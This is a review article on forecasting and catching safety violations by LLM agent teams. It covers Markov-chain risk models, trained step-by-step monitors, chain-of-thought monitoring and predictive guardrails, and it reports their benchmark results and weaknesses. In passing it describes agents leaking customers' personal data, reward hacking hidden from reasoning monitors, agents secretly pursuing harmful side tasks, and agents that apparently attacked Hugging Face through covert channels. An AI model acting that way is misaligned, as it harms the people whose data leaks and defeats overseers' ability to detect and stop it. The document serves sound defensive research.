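The monitor still has to recognise a violation when one occurs in a continuation. A language model first labels each step with simple facts, such as "the agent picked something up". A program then updates a formal version of the rule so that it contains only what remains to be done. If the rule requires the agent to pick up an object and later put it down, the remaining rule after the pickup is "put it down at some point".

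In three simulated environments, even small models that only labelled steps for the rule-tracking program outperformed the largest models that judged whole logs directly. In a separate test with artificial traces, the researchers varied the distance between two relevant events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models started making more mistakes at about ten steps and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models tested handled a simple rule well but did worse on a complex one.

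The labels can still be wrong. The models labelled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in a set of science experiments, but only 77% to 79% in a truck delivery task. A forecast based on wrong labels may be wrong even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

To test prediction, Alamdari and colleagues had agents deliver packages, cook meals and mix paints in simulations, with 40 runs per method. They reminded the agents of the rules at every step. The monitor looked three steps ahead and responded to a high risk in one of three ways. It could generate five alternative actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, add the remaining rule to the prompt, or have a copy of the model, instructed only to obey the rules, choose the next action.

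For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these responses reduced violations without a significant drop in task performance, but no single response worked best everywhere. Picking the best of three after the experiment also makes success more likely by chance, so an operator would have to choose a response on one set of runs and confirm it on another.

Sampling can miss violations and requires many model calls. If the true risk is 27%, there is about a 20% chance that five sampled continuations will contain no violation. If the risk is 1%, the monitor needs about 300 continuations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Each three-step continuation requires up to three further model calls, and the monitor repeats the whole procedure at every step.

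The sampled futures also leave out the agent's surroundings. In the researchers' formula, the agent receives no new input after the first sampled step, so the forecast contains its next few actions but not the results its tools would return. This may work for a short delivery plan, but it would work less well for the feedback agent, whose risk depends on whether the next query returns phone numbers.

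### Does the present state contain enough of the past?

A Markov chain gives the same forecast for any two runs in the same state, however they got there. Treating them alike is only right if the state includes everything in the past that affects what the agent will do next.

A state can easily leave out relevant information. In the stove example, one question is whether the agent has been away for at least ten minutes. The answer is no after both one minute and nine minutes, so the chain assigns both situations the same risk, even though the agent in the second has only one minute left to return.

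ProbGuard solves this problem in its driving tests by adding a countdown to the state. If a car must stop within ten seconds of a yellow light, the countdown starts at 100 and drops by one every tenth of a second, so the state always includes the time left. This makes the forecast more accurate, but the countdown has about 100 possible values, so the chain needs more data to estimate what happens from each one.

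Dhodapkar and Pishori used their own traces to test the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the present one, and a statistical test clearly rejected it. A chain that used only the present level predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. Including the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and including the one before that raised it to 83.6%. Yet a monitor that also used the previous level had the same detection and false alarm rates as the original. They take this as evidence that the simpler chain is good enough. But the rates would also match if most of the alarms depended on the kind of task and not on the path the agent took.

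*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that checks whether a chain fits a set of traces before anyone relies on the chain's forecasts. The first test compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts they would take. The second measures whether using the previous state as well as the present one improves predictions enough to justify a more complicated model. The program accepts the chain only if it passes both tests.

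The second test, for memory, is needed because the test of running times can accept a wrong chain. The researchers generated 15 sets of artificial traces in which the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. The test of running times accepted the wrong chain for all 15 sets, while the test for memory rejected it every time. A chain can therefore predict how long runs take and still give misleading forecasts for particular runs. In other experiments, the program accepted chains for seven agent frameworks, but these traces were also artificial. The checks worked on data with known properties, but the experiments didn't establish that real agents behave like Markov chains.

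### Do the rates stay the same?

The chain's estimates are also accurate only if agents behave after deployment as they did when the traces were recorded. Suppose the company gives its feedback agent a new email tool, and the chance of moving from elevated to violation rises from 0.1 to 0.2, while the chance of finishing falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The risk of an eventual leak doubles, from 18% to 36% in the safe state and from 27% to 55% in the elevated state. A monitor that uses the old chain still reports the lower figures. With a threshold of 0.25, it should now raise an alarm at the start, but it waits until the agent enters the elevated state.

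New models, tools and tasks can change the rates, and so can the monitor. Once it starts to interrupt elevated runs, new traces no longer show how those runs would have ended. An operator who re-estimates the chain from these traces may wrongly conclude that the elevated state has become harmless, and switch off the monitor that was preventing violations.

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it during monitoring, though its developers list online updates as future work. Dhodapkar and Pishori offer some evidence that rates can carry over from one model to another. The chance of moving from mild to violated was 11.6% with Claude Haiku as the agent and 11.9% with Claude Sonnet. But they had only 19 Haiku traces, from the same simulated tasks, and both models come from the same company. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that rates can be less stable, since serious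 communication between OpenAI's agents had become much more frequent during a single training run.

### From one agent to ten

The number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents in a team. If each of ten agents can be in one of four states, the team can be in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, and the table of possible moves between them would have about 1.1 trillion entries. A thousand recorded runs of 50 steps each would visit at most 50,000 joint states, less than 5% of the total, and most of those only once. ProbGuard reports computing times for chains of up to 32 states and names scalability as a key challenge.

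A monitor can underestimate the risk if it gives each agent its own chain. This reduces the problem to ten chains with four states each, but multiplying their probabilities assumes that the agents act independently. Suppose the database reader saves a table of phone numbers in a shared folder in 10% of runs, and the sender attaches a file from that folder in 10% of runs. If the two events are independent, both happen in 1% of runs. If the sender attaches a file whenever it finds a new one, and the reader's table is the only new file, both happen in 10%. Each agent's record looks the same in both cases, so a monitor that uses separate chains cannot detect that the risk is ten times higher in the second.

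There are compromises between these extremes. If all ten agents are interchangeable, the monitor only needs to know how many are in each state, and there are 286 ways to distribute ten agents over four states. That might suit a group of identical test agents, but not a team in which only one member can send email. For such a team, a designer could define the group's state by the answers to a few questions about the rule, such as whether personal data has reached the sender. This keeps the chain small, but it preserves the interaction that matters only if the designer has thought of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a package server, which a designer would probably not have thought to ask about.

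No published test has applied these forecasting methods to a team of interacting agents. ProbGuard, SafetyDrift and the sampling monitor of Alamdari and colleagues each followed one agent at a time. The driving simulations included other vehicles, but only as part of the monitored car's surroundings. *Dream2Discern* does present a forecasting model for teams, which reads the joint trace of several agents and updates a failure score after every step. This model does not need a list of joint states, but it predicts whether the team will fail at its task, not whether it will break a particular safety rule.

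## Can a monitor spot trouble while the agents are still working?

A Markov chain works only if someone defines its states in advance, whereas a language model can read the messages and tool results directly and learn from earlier runs to recognise trouble. Some monitors of this kind learn to recognise an error that an agent has just made, while others estimate whether the run will fail. A monitor can also read the agents' reasoning, where a plan may appear before any agent acts on it.

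### A verdict after every step

AgentForesight is a language model with 7 billion parameters that checks a team of agents' run after every step. It outputs either "continue" or "alarm", and with an alarm it also gives the step where the decisive error occurred and the agent responsible. Zhang and colleagues trained it on AFTraj-2K, a dataset of 2,272 runs they built for the purpose.

| Type of task | Sound runs | Failed runs | Failures with a planted error | Average steps |
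|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 361 | 247 | 247 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics | 395 | 397 | 333 | 16.2 |
| Open-ended questions and web research | 402 | 470 | 148 | 8.4 |

The paper gives 322 natural failures for these tasks, and subtracting them from the total leaves the 148 planted errors in the last row. The teams the paper describes in detail had only two members each: a programmer and a tester, a solver and a verifier, or a manager and a search agent. GPT-5.4-mini played every role.

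The researchers planted errors by rewriting one step of a successful run to include a mistake, such as a miscalculation or a skipped check. They kept only the runs that then failed. In one example, a tester had just received a message that all tests passed. The researchers rewrote the next step to state that the program had an off-by-one error, and the tester rejected a correct solution. A monitor can spot this contradiction by comparing two neighbouring steps, so planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

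The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find the decisive error in each natural failure. They called the model five times to propose candidate steps, then three more times to check each candidate. They accepted a step if at least two of the three checks confirmed that it existed, contained a real error, had caused the failure and was the earliest such step. Because the same model proposed and checked the steps, it could have repeated the same misjudgement throughout.

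### Which error is decisive?

The paper defines the decisive error with a formula. In simplified notation:

*k*\* = min { *k* : some correction at step *k*, with some possible continuation, leads to success }

Zhang and colleagues explain this as the earliest step with an error that no later step can recover from. The leaked email shows that the formula does not match this explanation.

Step 1 is decisive under the formula, because rewriting the planner's request could also have prevented the leak, even though the request had no fault. But even step 2 is too early under the explanation, because the writer could still leave out the names and the checker could still object. The leak becomes unavoidable only when the sender sends the email at step 5, or at step 4 if the sender always sends what the checker approves.

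To arrive at step 2, we have to instead choose the earliest step that contains a real mistake and whose correction would probably have prevented the failure. The labels in AFTraj-2K are closest to this rule. For planted errors, the researchers checked only that one continuation failed, not that every continuation would.

This matters when the monitor stops a run. A correct alarm means an agent has made a serious mistake, but the other agents might still have repaired it. Among the invented reruns of the email example that restarted after the faulty query, four out of ten leaked nothing.

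In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang and colleagues report an 85.7% success rate for edited continuations of failed runs. Most failures in these mathematics and coding runs came from planted errors, and a continuation that starts before the planted error no longer contains it. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents recover from their own mistakes.

### Training on both sides of an error

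The first stage of training uses 1,902 of the prefix pairs described earlier, one ending just before the decisive error ("continue") and one including it ("alarm"). The researchers sampled answers from the untrained model and sorted them into right and wrong ones. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*v*\*) / π₀(*v*\*) ) − log( π(*v*) / π₀(*v*) ) ] )

*v*\* is the right verdict and *v* is a wrong one. π is the probability the model in training gives a verdict, and π₀ is the probability the untrained model gave it. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong verdict to the right one. The two prefixes in a pair differ by one step but require opposite verdicts, so the model cannot get both right from the run's topic alone.

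The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes answers with a higher reward than the group's average more likely.

| Right verdict | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continue | +1 |
| Continue | Alarm | −1 |
| Alarm | Continue | −1 |
| Alarm | Alarm | Up to +1, depending on the step and agent named |

As with AgenTracer, a guess close to the right step earns part of the reward.

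The rewards also discourage forecasting. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm after reading the database reader's query result because it correctly predicts that the writer will make a serious mistake next. If that mistake is the labelled error, the monitor loses a point for being early. In both stages, the right answer is "continue" until the error appears in the trace, although Zhang and colleagues say that the first stage gives the model a "risk-anticipation prior".

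### What the scores contain

The researchers tested AgentForesight on 332 runs that they had kept out of training. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of runs:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed run, alarm names the right step | 97 |
| Failed run, alarm names the wrong step | 28 |
| Failed run, no alarm | 38 |
| Sound run, false alarm | 4 |
| Sound run, no alarm | 165 |

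The monitor raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failed runs, a recall of 77%. It named the right step in 59.5% of all failed runs. In the 28 runs where it raised an alarm but named the wrong step, it was off by only one step in 21. The false alarm rate was 2.4%.

The paper's main score, Exact-F1, combines the share of failed runs in which the monitor names the right step with the share of alarms that do so. With 97 correct steps, 163 failed runs and 129 alarms, it is 2 × 97 / (163 + 129), or 66.4%. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out false alarms and would give 67.4%, but the published score includes them.)

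| Monitor | Exact-F1, coding | Exact-F1, mathematics | Exact-F1, open-ended | Exact-F1, all | False alarm rate | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 38.20 | 10.39 | 14.00 | 21.05 | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.81 | 24.39 | 40.68 | 27.43 | 85.8% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.32 | 50.34 | 41.77 | 46.56 | 43.2% | 54.0% |
| AgentForesight | 78.87 | 77.36 | 48.70 | 66.44 | 2.4% | 59.5% |

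DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, which included none of the strongest models of autumn 2026. It identified the right step in 88 failed runs, only nine fewer than AgentForesight. The larger difference is in false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised 73 and AgentForesight raised four, so training mainly taught the small model when not to raise an alarm. If the paper calculated both scores the same way, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also raised an alarm in about 142 of the 163 failed runs, 17 more than AgentForesight.

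Used alone, the first training stage raised Exact-F1 from 21.05 to 35.63, and the second raised it to 50.42. But on open-ended tasks, the second stage alone reached only 19.05, compared with 48.70 for both stages together.

AgentForesight's lead is also much smaller on open-ended tasks, the only group in which most failures arose naturally. In coding, every failure contained a planted error. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the planted errors may not explain the whole gap, but 48.70 is probably a better guide to natural failures than 66.44.

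### How clean were the sound runs?

A run counted as sound only if its final answer was right, no tool call failed, and GPT-5.4 judged that every step served the task. These filters keep hidden errors out of the training data, but they also remove runs in which agents make a mistake and recover.

AgentForesight raised a false alarm in one mathematics run after a tool marked the verifier's answer wrong because 13 is not 11. The verifier recalculated, obtained 11 and finished correctly, but AgentForesight had treated the temporary mismatch as a decisive error. All three false alarms in mathematics followed this pattern. Ordinary runs probably contain more such corrections than the filtered ones, so the false alarm rate in use is likely to exceed 2.4%. Almost half of the test runs failed, a much higher failure rate than most operators would accept.

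In this dataset, a run fails if it does not complete its task, whether or not it harms anyone. For example, a search agent fails if it gives a hotel's name when the user asked for its location. But the five feedback agents could count as successful if the company had asked only for an accurate summary and nobody tested for personal data.

### Comparisons with other data and methods

Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentForesight on Who&When, the benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. They report that it found the right step in 57.69% of cases and the right agent in 73.08%, compared with 38.10% and 66.67% for GPT-4.1. This would be remarkable, since reviewers that read the whole log have usually done much worse.

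However, the percentages cannot all be based on the same number of runs. AgentForesight's figures fit 15 and 19 out of 26, while GPT-4.1's fit 16 and 28 out of 42. The researchers may have left out runs in which a monitor raised no alarm. If so, AgentForesight may have found no more errors than GPT-4.1, although its alarms were more often right. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it cannot provide a false alarm rate.

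The paper's comparison with after-the-fact review is weak. Its reviewer, AgentDebug-7B, was an untrained 7-billion-parameter model with a prompt adapted from AgentDebug. It had the complete trace but reached an Exact-F1 of only 9.63. This score shows that a small model used the full trace badly, but it doesn't establish that knowing the outcome is useless. A fair test would train the same model twice, once on prefixes and once on complete traces.

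The same problem affects the comparison with self-reflection, in which a model judges whether each step contains a critical error. That method scored 23.38 with the same base model. Zhang and colleagues plausibly argue that an agent checking its own work is likely to repeat the assumptions behind its mistake. But they trained AgentForesight for its task and only prompted the self-reflecting model, so the difference in scores may come from the training.

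AgentForesight is fast enough for many uses. A check took 1.03 seconds on a powerful data-centre processor and 4.73 seconds on a smaller one, compared with 25.77 seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its online service. Waiting for every verdict would add about 12 seconds to a run of average length. If the agents did not wait, the next one might act before the alarm arrived.

The paper scores a monitor on whether it identifies the step where the error occurred, not on when it raises the alarm, so the scores do not measure lead time. A monitor that reports at step 9 that the error occurred at step 6 gets full credit, even if the harm occurred at step 7.

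### Learning from the final outcome

Labelling the decisive error in thousands of runs is expensive and uncertain. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor with only one label per run, which was whether the run succeeded. They used 62,227 runs from four agent benchmarks covering websites, customer service, command-line work and a mixture of other tasks. None of the benchmarks tests multi-agent teams.

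PrefixGuard turns each step into a record with fields such as the action, the tool and its result. A small neural network assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 kinds of event, with probabilities when the choice is unclear. A second network keeps a running summary of these events and updates its risk estimate after every step. A language model helps design the record format before training, but the monitor doesn't call one during a run.

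The monitor estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within *H* more steps. For a run of length *T*, the training label after step *t* is:

label = 1 if the run failed and *T* − *t* ≤ *H*, otherwise 0

If a run fails after 20 steps and *H* is 3, the labels are 1 after steps 17 to 20 and 0 before that. This method does not require finding the decisive error, which an agent may have made at step 5. With no limit on *H*, every prefix of a failed run gets the label 1.

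The researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs kept out of training. They recorded each run's highest risk score and placed the threshold so that about 10% of these runs would trigger an alarm. For the website tasks, they had 136 such runs and put the threshold just above the 124th-lowest score. The table shows the results on test runs, averaged over three rounds of training.

| Benchmark | Horizon *H* | Recall | False alarm rate | Share of the run left at the alarm |
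|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | No limit | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | No limit | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 3 steps | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | No limit | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
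| TerminalBench (command line) | No limit | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

The last column is an average over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero. Looking further ahead gave earlier alarms on every benchmark but reduced recall on three.

Huang and colleagues therefore measure a kind of lead time, from the alarm to the end of the run rather than to the harm. If an agent leaks data at step 3 of a 20-step run and the alarm comes at step 13, 35% of the run is left, but the alarm is ten steps too late to prevent the leak.

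PrefixGuard ranked risky prefixes better than four older methods for monitoring software logs and business processes, at every horizon on every benchmark. It also did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged a sample of prefixes without special training. That test was hard for the language model because it had to predict whether a run would fail within three steps, and a model can recognise a serious error without being able to tell how long the agent will carry on afterwards.

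The monitor may warn so far ahead partly because it has seen the tasks before. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the monitor could learn which tasks agents usually fail. Shi and Assunção found that predictors for coding agents relied heavily on this information. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents.

An agent can also complete its task successfully while breaking a rule. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail customer-service runs against five rules, such as a limit on where an agent may send a refund. Of 265 runs the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained only on outcomes would learn to treat these runs as acceptable. The researchers found the violations by combining a simplified, readable version of PrefixGuard with explicit rules, then confirmed each one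 in the original trace.

### Making the training examples harder

Dream2Discern, published in October 2026, estimates after each step whether the run will eventually fail. To improve the monitor without collecting more runs, it makes the existing examples harder.

Training alternates between two steps. The first looks for a small change to the monitor's internal weights that makes its predictions worse on a batch of prefixes. The second trains the monitor to predict the right outcomes despite this change. In simplified notation, with Θ for the monitor's trainable weights, *V* for the temporary change and *L* for the prediction error:

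min over Θ of [ max over small *V* of *L*(Θ, *V*) ]

The developers remove *V* before using the monitor. They tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K and on StepShield, a safety benchmark in which a failure is a policy violation. StepShield's test runs came from incident types that did not appear in training.

| Monitor | AUROC, AFTraj-2K | Runs classified correctly, AFTraj-2K | AUROC, StepShield | Runs classified correctly, StepShield |
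|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight, retested | 0.84 | 77.1% | 0.83 | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 63.9% | 0.96 | 87.0% |
| Dream2Discern, 8 billion parameters | 0.96 | 91.5% | 0.94 | 87.5% |

Dream2Discern's advantage over AgentForesight is smaller than the table suggests. In the original test, AgentForesight correctly classified 290 of 332 runs (87.3%). The retest limited it to 2,048 tokens of context and left out the last step of each run. On StepShield, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as Dream2Discern without special training.

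With a 4-billion-parameter model, the harder examples raised the share of correct classifications on StepShield from 84.7% to 90.3%, but on AFTraj-2K the share fell slightly, from 91.0% to 90.4%. Each comparison used one round of training. To catch 95% of failures, the 8-billion-parameter version would still raise false alarms on 32% of sound runs in AFTraj-2K and 53% in StepShield.

Zhang and colleagues measure timeliness as a share of the run's length. Their accuracy and timeliness scores together imply that, in the failed runs it caught, the larger version of their monitor raised its first alarm on average 36% to 43% of the way through on AFTraj-2K and at least 64% of the way through on StepShield. As with PrefixGuard, these figures do not give the time left before harm.

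Dream2Discern also does less forecasting than its output suggests, because for failed runs its training data includes only prefixes that already contain the labelled error. In one example, a tester replaced a correct program for finding a median with one that finds a maximum. The monitor didn't raise its alarm until that step, which was still two steps before the environment reported a failed test.

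None of the three papers tested what happens when an alarm interrupts the agents. They measured how well the monitors classify recorded runs, so their results don't show how many failures the monitors would prevent.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

A monitor that reads chains of thought may get an earlier sign of trouble. Suppose the writer in the feedback team reasons that the complaints will be more convincing with customers' names attached. A monitor that reads this reasoning could raise an alarm before the draft exists, while one that reads only messages and actions would have to wait for the draft.

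The monitor can be another language model that receives an agent's reasoning along with the task, the rules and the latest actions. It looks for statements that the agent intends to break a rule or knows an action is outside its task. Such a statement doesn't prove that the agent will act, since the agent may consider an option and reject it. The reasoning may also leave out something that affects the action. In the shared-file example, neither the reader nor the sender planned a leak, so neither agent's reasoning had to mention one.

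In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, monitoring the chain of thought caught this behaviour far better than monitoring actions alone. Baker and colleagues also warned against using the monitor's verdict as a training reward, because the model may then learn to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning.

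Monitors are still far from perfect in harder tests. On SHADE-Arena (2025), a benchmark of agents that secretly pursue a harmful side task, the best monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, as cited by Zhang and colleagues.

OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack and its September alert provide evidence from real incidents, but they do not give a reliable figure for recall. To calculate recall, OpenAI would need to know how many cases its monitor missed.

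Results can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its earlier models, so a monitor may have lower recall on Astra than on an older model.

The trained monitors give only a rough idea of how much seeing the agents' reasoning helps in monitoring teams. AgentForesight's prompt has a field for each agent's thoughts, while Dream2Discern leaves the stored thoughts out of its AFTraj-2K input and still classifies more than 90% of the runs correctly. Many task failures are evidently visible in messages and tool results. But the two monitors differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and detecting a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is different from detecting a deliberate breach of the rules. Researchers could measure how much reasoning helps by training the same monitor with and without it, then comparing how many steps before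 the harm each version raises its alarm.

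## Does predicting the consequences of each action make agents safer?

Trained monitors such as AgentForesight mostly judge what agents have already done. A guardrail, a program that can stop or change an agent's actions, can instead examine a proposed action before the agent takes it. Some guardrails do this with a world model, which predicts how the action would change the environment.

### Checking the email before it goes out

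In the feedback example, the sender proposes to email the summary to 400 shops. The guardrail holds the email back and gives the world model the task, the company's rules, the latest steps and the text of the email. The world model predicts that 400 outside businesses will receive customers' names and phone numbers, and that this can't be undone. The guardrail compares this prediction with the rule that personal data must never leave the company and finds a violation.

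The guardrail can then either warn the sender, who decides whether to send the email anyway, or block the email. If it blocks the email, the sender receives the reason and has to propose another action, which the guardrail also checks. For example, the sender might return the draft to the writer and later send a version without names.

This step needs little foresight, because a program that searches the email for phone numbers would give the same result. Prediction should be more useful when an action looks harmless and the damage comes later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs a different version of Python for a project and changes the one the operating system relies on. The project now runs, but other programs on the computer break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

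### Four ways to predict and intervene

SafePred prompts a language model to predict, in words, how an agent's proposed action will change the screen and how it will affect the rest of the task, for example by making a later step impossible. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider this unreliable when the environment can change at any time. The model also lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

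Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a model called Vanguard to write a short summary of how the run will probably continue, and then to judge the run's safety with the help of that summary. In simplified form, a summary earned this reward during training:

reward = 0.5 × similarity to what really happened next + 0.5 × quality of the safety verdicts based on it

The second half matters because an accurate summary can still omit the one event that makes the run dangerous. When the researchers rewarded only similarity, attacks succeeded twice as often.

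*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) can act one step earlier. It places a guardrail on the server that gives agents tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. When an agent calls a tool, the guardrail predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. A critical state is still safe, but at least one available tool could cause serious harm from there. The guardrail blocks calls that lead to an unsafe state, and removes dangerous tools from the list before the agent chooses its next action. After the query in the feedback example, it could hide the tool for emailing people outside the company. The agents could keep working on the draft, but they could not send even harmless emails outside the company until the tool was available again.

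Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, do without written predictions. Their small neural network condenses the run so far into a set of numbers and predicts how these will change after the proposed action. From the result it calculates one score for immediate harm and another for harm that is building up. The training target for the second score is 1 at the harmful step and falls with distance from it:

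target = exp( −(*d* − 1) / ρ )

Here *d* is the number of steps left before the harmful one, and ρ controls how quickly the target falls. With ρ = 2, for example, the target is 1 when *d* = 1 and 0.14 when *d* = 5. It is zero beyond a set distance. The guardrail allows, holds or blocks the action depending on the scores. A check takes 25 milliseconds on average, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same comparison.

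### The results in their favour

All four papers report large improvements, in tests that each follow a single agent.

| Guardrail | Test and measure | No guardrail | Rival guardrail | New guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | WASP: tasks completed within the rules | 51.2% | 67.9% (HarmonyGuard) | 96.4% |
| SafeMCP | ToolEmu: safety score with GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.89 (RL-Guard) | 0.99 |
| JANUS | LPS-Bench: attack success rate | 84.2% | 32.3% (Qwen3-8B) | 7.5% |
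| DreamGuard | SafetyDrift: false alarm rate at 96.3% recall | – | 33.3% (TRACES) | 3.7% |

The SafePred comparison is fair in one important respect, because both guardrails used the same language model, Qwen3-Max. But WASP tests instructions that attackers plant on websites, which Chen and colleagues class as a short-term risk. They tested long-term risks on 44 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Without a guardrail, the agent followed the rules in 41 of them, leaving only three violations to prevent. SafePred prevented all three, as did a general safety prompt, but with that prompt the agent completed just one of the 44 tasks. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35.0%, but this repeats the figure for the whole benchmark. From the paper's other numbers, the rate works out to 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a guardrail.

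SafeMCP made GPT-4o much safer and lowered its usefulness slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22, while RL-Guard lowered usefulness to 0.09. However, the researchers built part of SafeMCP's training data with ToolEmu's tools, so SafeMCP may do less well with unfamiliar ones.

Lin and colleagues likewise trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, where the kind of task alone predicts violations almost as well as a Markov chain does. On AgentDojo, which they did not use for training, DreamGuard caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones. They also retested SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it caught 37.0% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 44.4% of safe ones. SafePred is meant for agents that operate a screen, so these results may mainly reflect the change of setting.

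These scores measure the whole guardrail, but researchers can isolate the effect of prediction by removing it and leaving the rest unchanged. When Xiong and colleagues trained their model without the prediction task, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 14.9%, and the share of AgentDojo's harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 68.0% to 52.6%. When they gave the full model a summary of what actually happened next, the attack success rate fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, so the model's own predictions achieved most of the reduction that perfect ones would have.

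Prediction helped DreamGuard mainly by reducing false alarms. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark that includes data leaks and stolen credentials, DreamGuard caught about 77% of unsafe runs with prediction and 76% without it, but prediction cut its false alarm rate from 25.4% to 9.8%. When Chen and colleagues removed long-term prediction from SafePred, compliance on OS-Harm returned to about 41 of 44 tasks, so the benefit measured in that test depends on the same three tasks.

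Much of Vanguard's protection also comes late in a run. When Xiong and colleagues gave it only the first quarter of each run, the average attack success rate was 28.0%, almost four times as high as when it had the whole run.

### Advice or a veto

A high safety score does not reveal whether the predictions were right, or whether the agent used them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, therefore studied the steps between a prediction and the resulting action. They built a guardrail modelled on SafePred and compared three conditions:

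- No prediction: the agent relies on its own judgement.
- Advice: the agent can ask the world model about an action, but it decides whether to ask and whether to follow the answer.
- Blocking: the guardrail checks proposed actions, stops those it considers too risky and checks each revised proposal again.

Four models were each tested as the agent, and by default the same model also made the predictions. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-like workflows. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent violates limits on tools, resources or information flow. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

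| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, blocking | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advice | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

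Blocking raised the safety scores of all four models. Qwen3.5-27B gained 8.3 points in safety and lost 1.2 in completion, while GLM-5.3-Flash gained 10.1 points in safety and lost 8.4 in completion. Advice had mixed effects and lowered the safety scores of these two models.

The smallest differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also paired Qwen3.5-27B with two other prediction models, and each time they measured a new baseline in which the agent received no predictions. The three baselines ranged from 76.8 to 78.8, and Gemini's gain of 2.7 points from blocking is not much larger than that 2-point spread. The evidence that advice does harm is stronger, at least for Qwen3.5-27B, which lost between 3.4 and 5.9 points with all three prediction models.

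The second benchmark, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks such as cleaning a fan. The main measure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and demonstrably met the safety requirements. Blocking raised this share only for Gemini, from 20.4% to 33.0%, and lowered it slightly or moderately for the other three.

Even Gemini's improvement is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 157 scored runs without prediction but 94 with blocking, so the two conditions may not have covered the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra never asked for advice on the household tasks, yet its share of safe successes was 27.5% without the option and 22.0% with it, so predictions can't explain that difference of more than five points. For Qwen3.5-27B, the decrease under blocking corresponds to one run in 161. The household results give no good reason to think that blocking helps in general,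 but they don't establish that it does harm.

Blocking also used far more tokens. On the digital tasks it used about 850,000 per task, 6.31 times as many as running without prediction, because the guardrail has to reread the history and the rules for every proposal, and the agent has to replan after every refusal. On the household tasks it used 3.15 times as many.

### Taking a forecast as reassurance

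Agents that could ask for advice did so in 25% to 47% of the digital runs, depending on the model. They evidently reacted to the advice, changing their action after 88% to 95% of the consultations that Zhao and colleagues could link to a next action, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%.

Individual runs suggest how advice can make matters worse. In one, an agent asked the world model about a compliance report before filing it. The world model predicted zero risk, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. In another, an agent handling an appeal over a deleted video treated a zero-risk prediction as a sign that it had met all the conditions for going ahead. That run also contained a violation. The sender in the feedback example could make the same mistake if it doubted the phone numbers, received a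 low risk score and sent the email without asking the planner.

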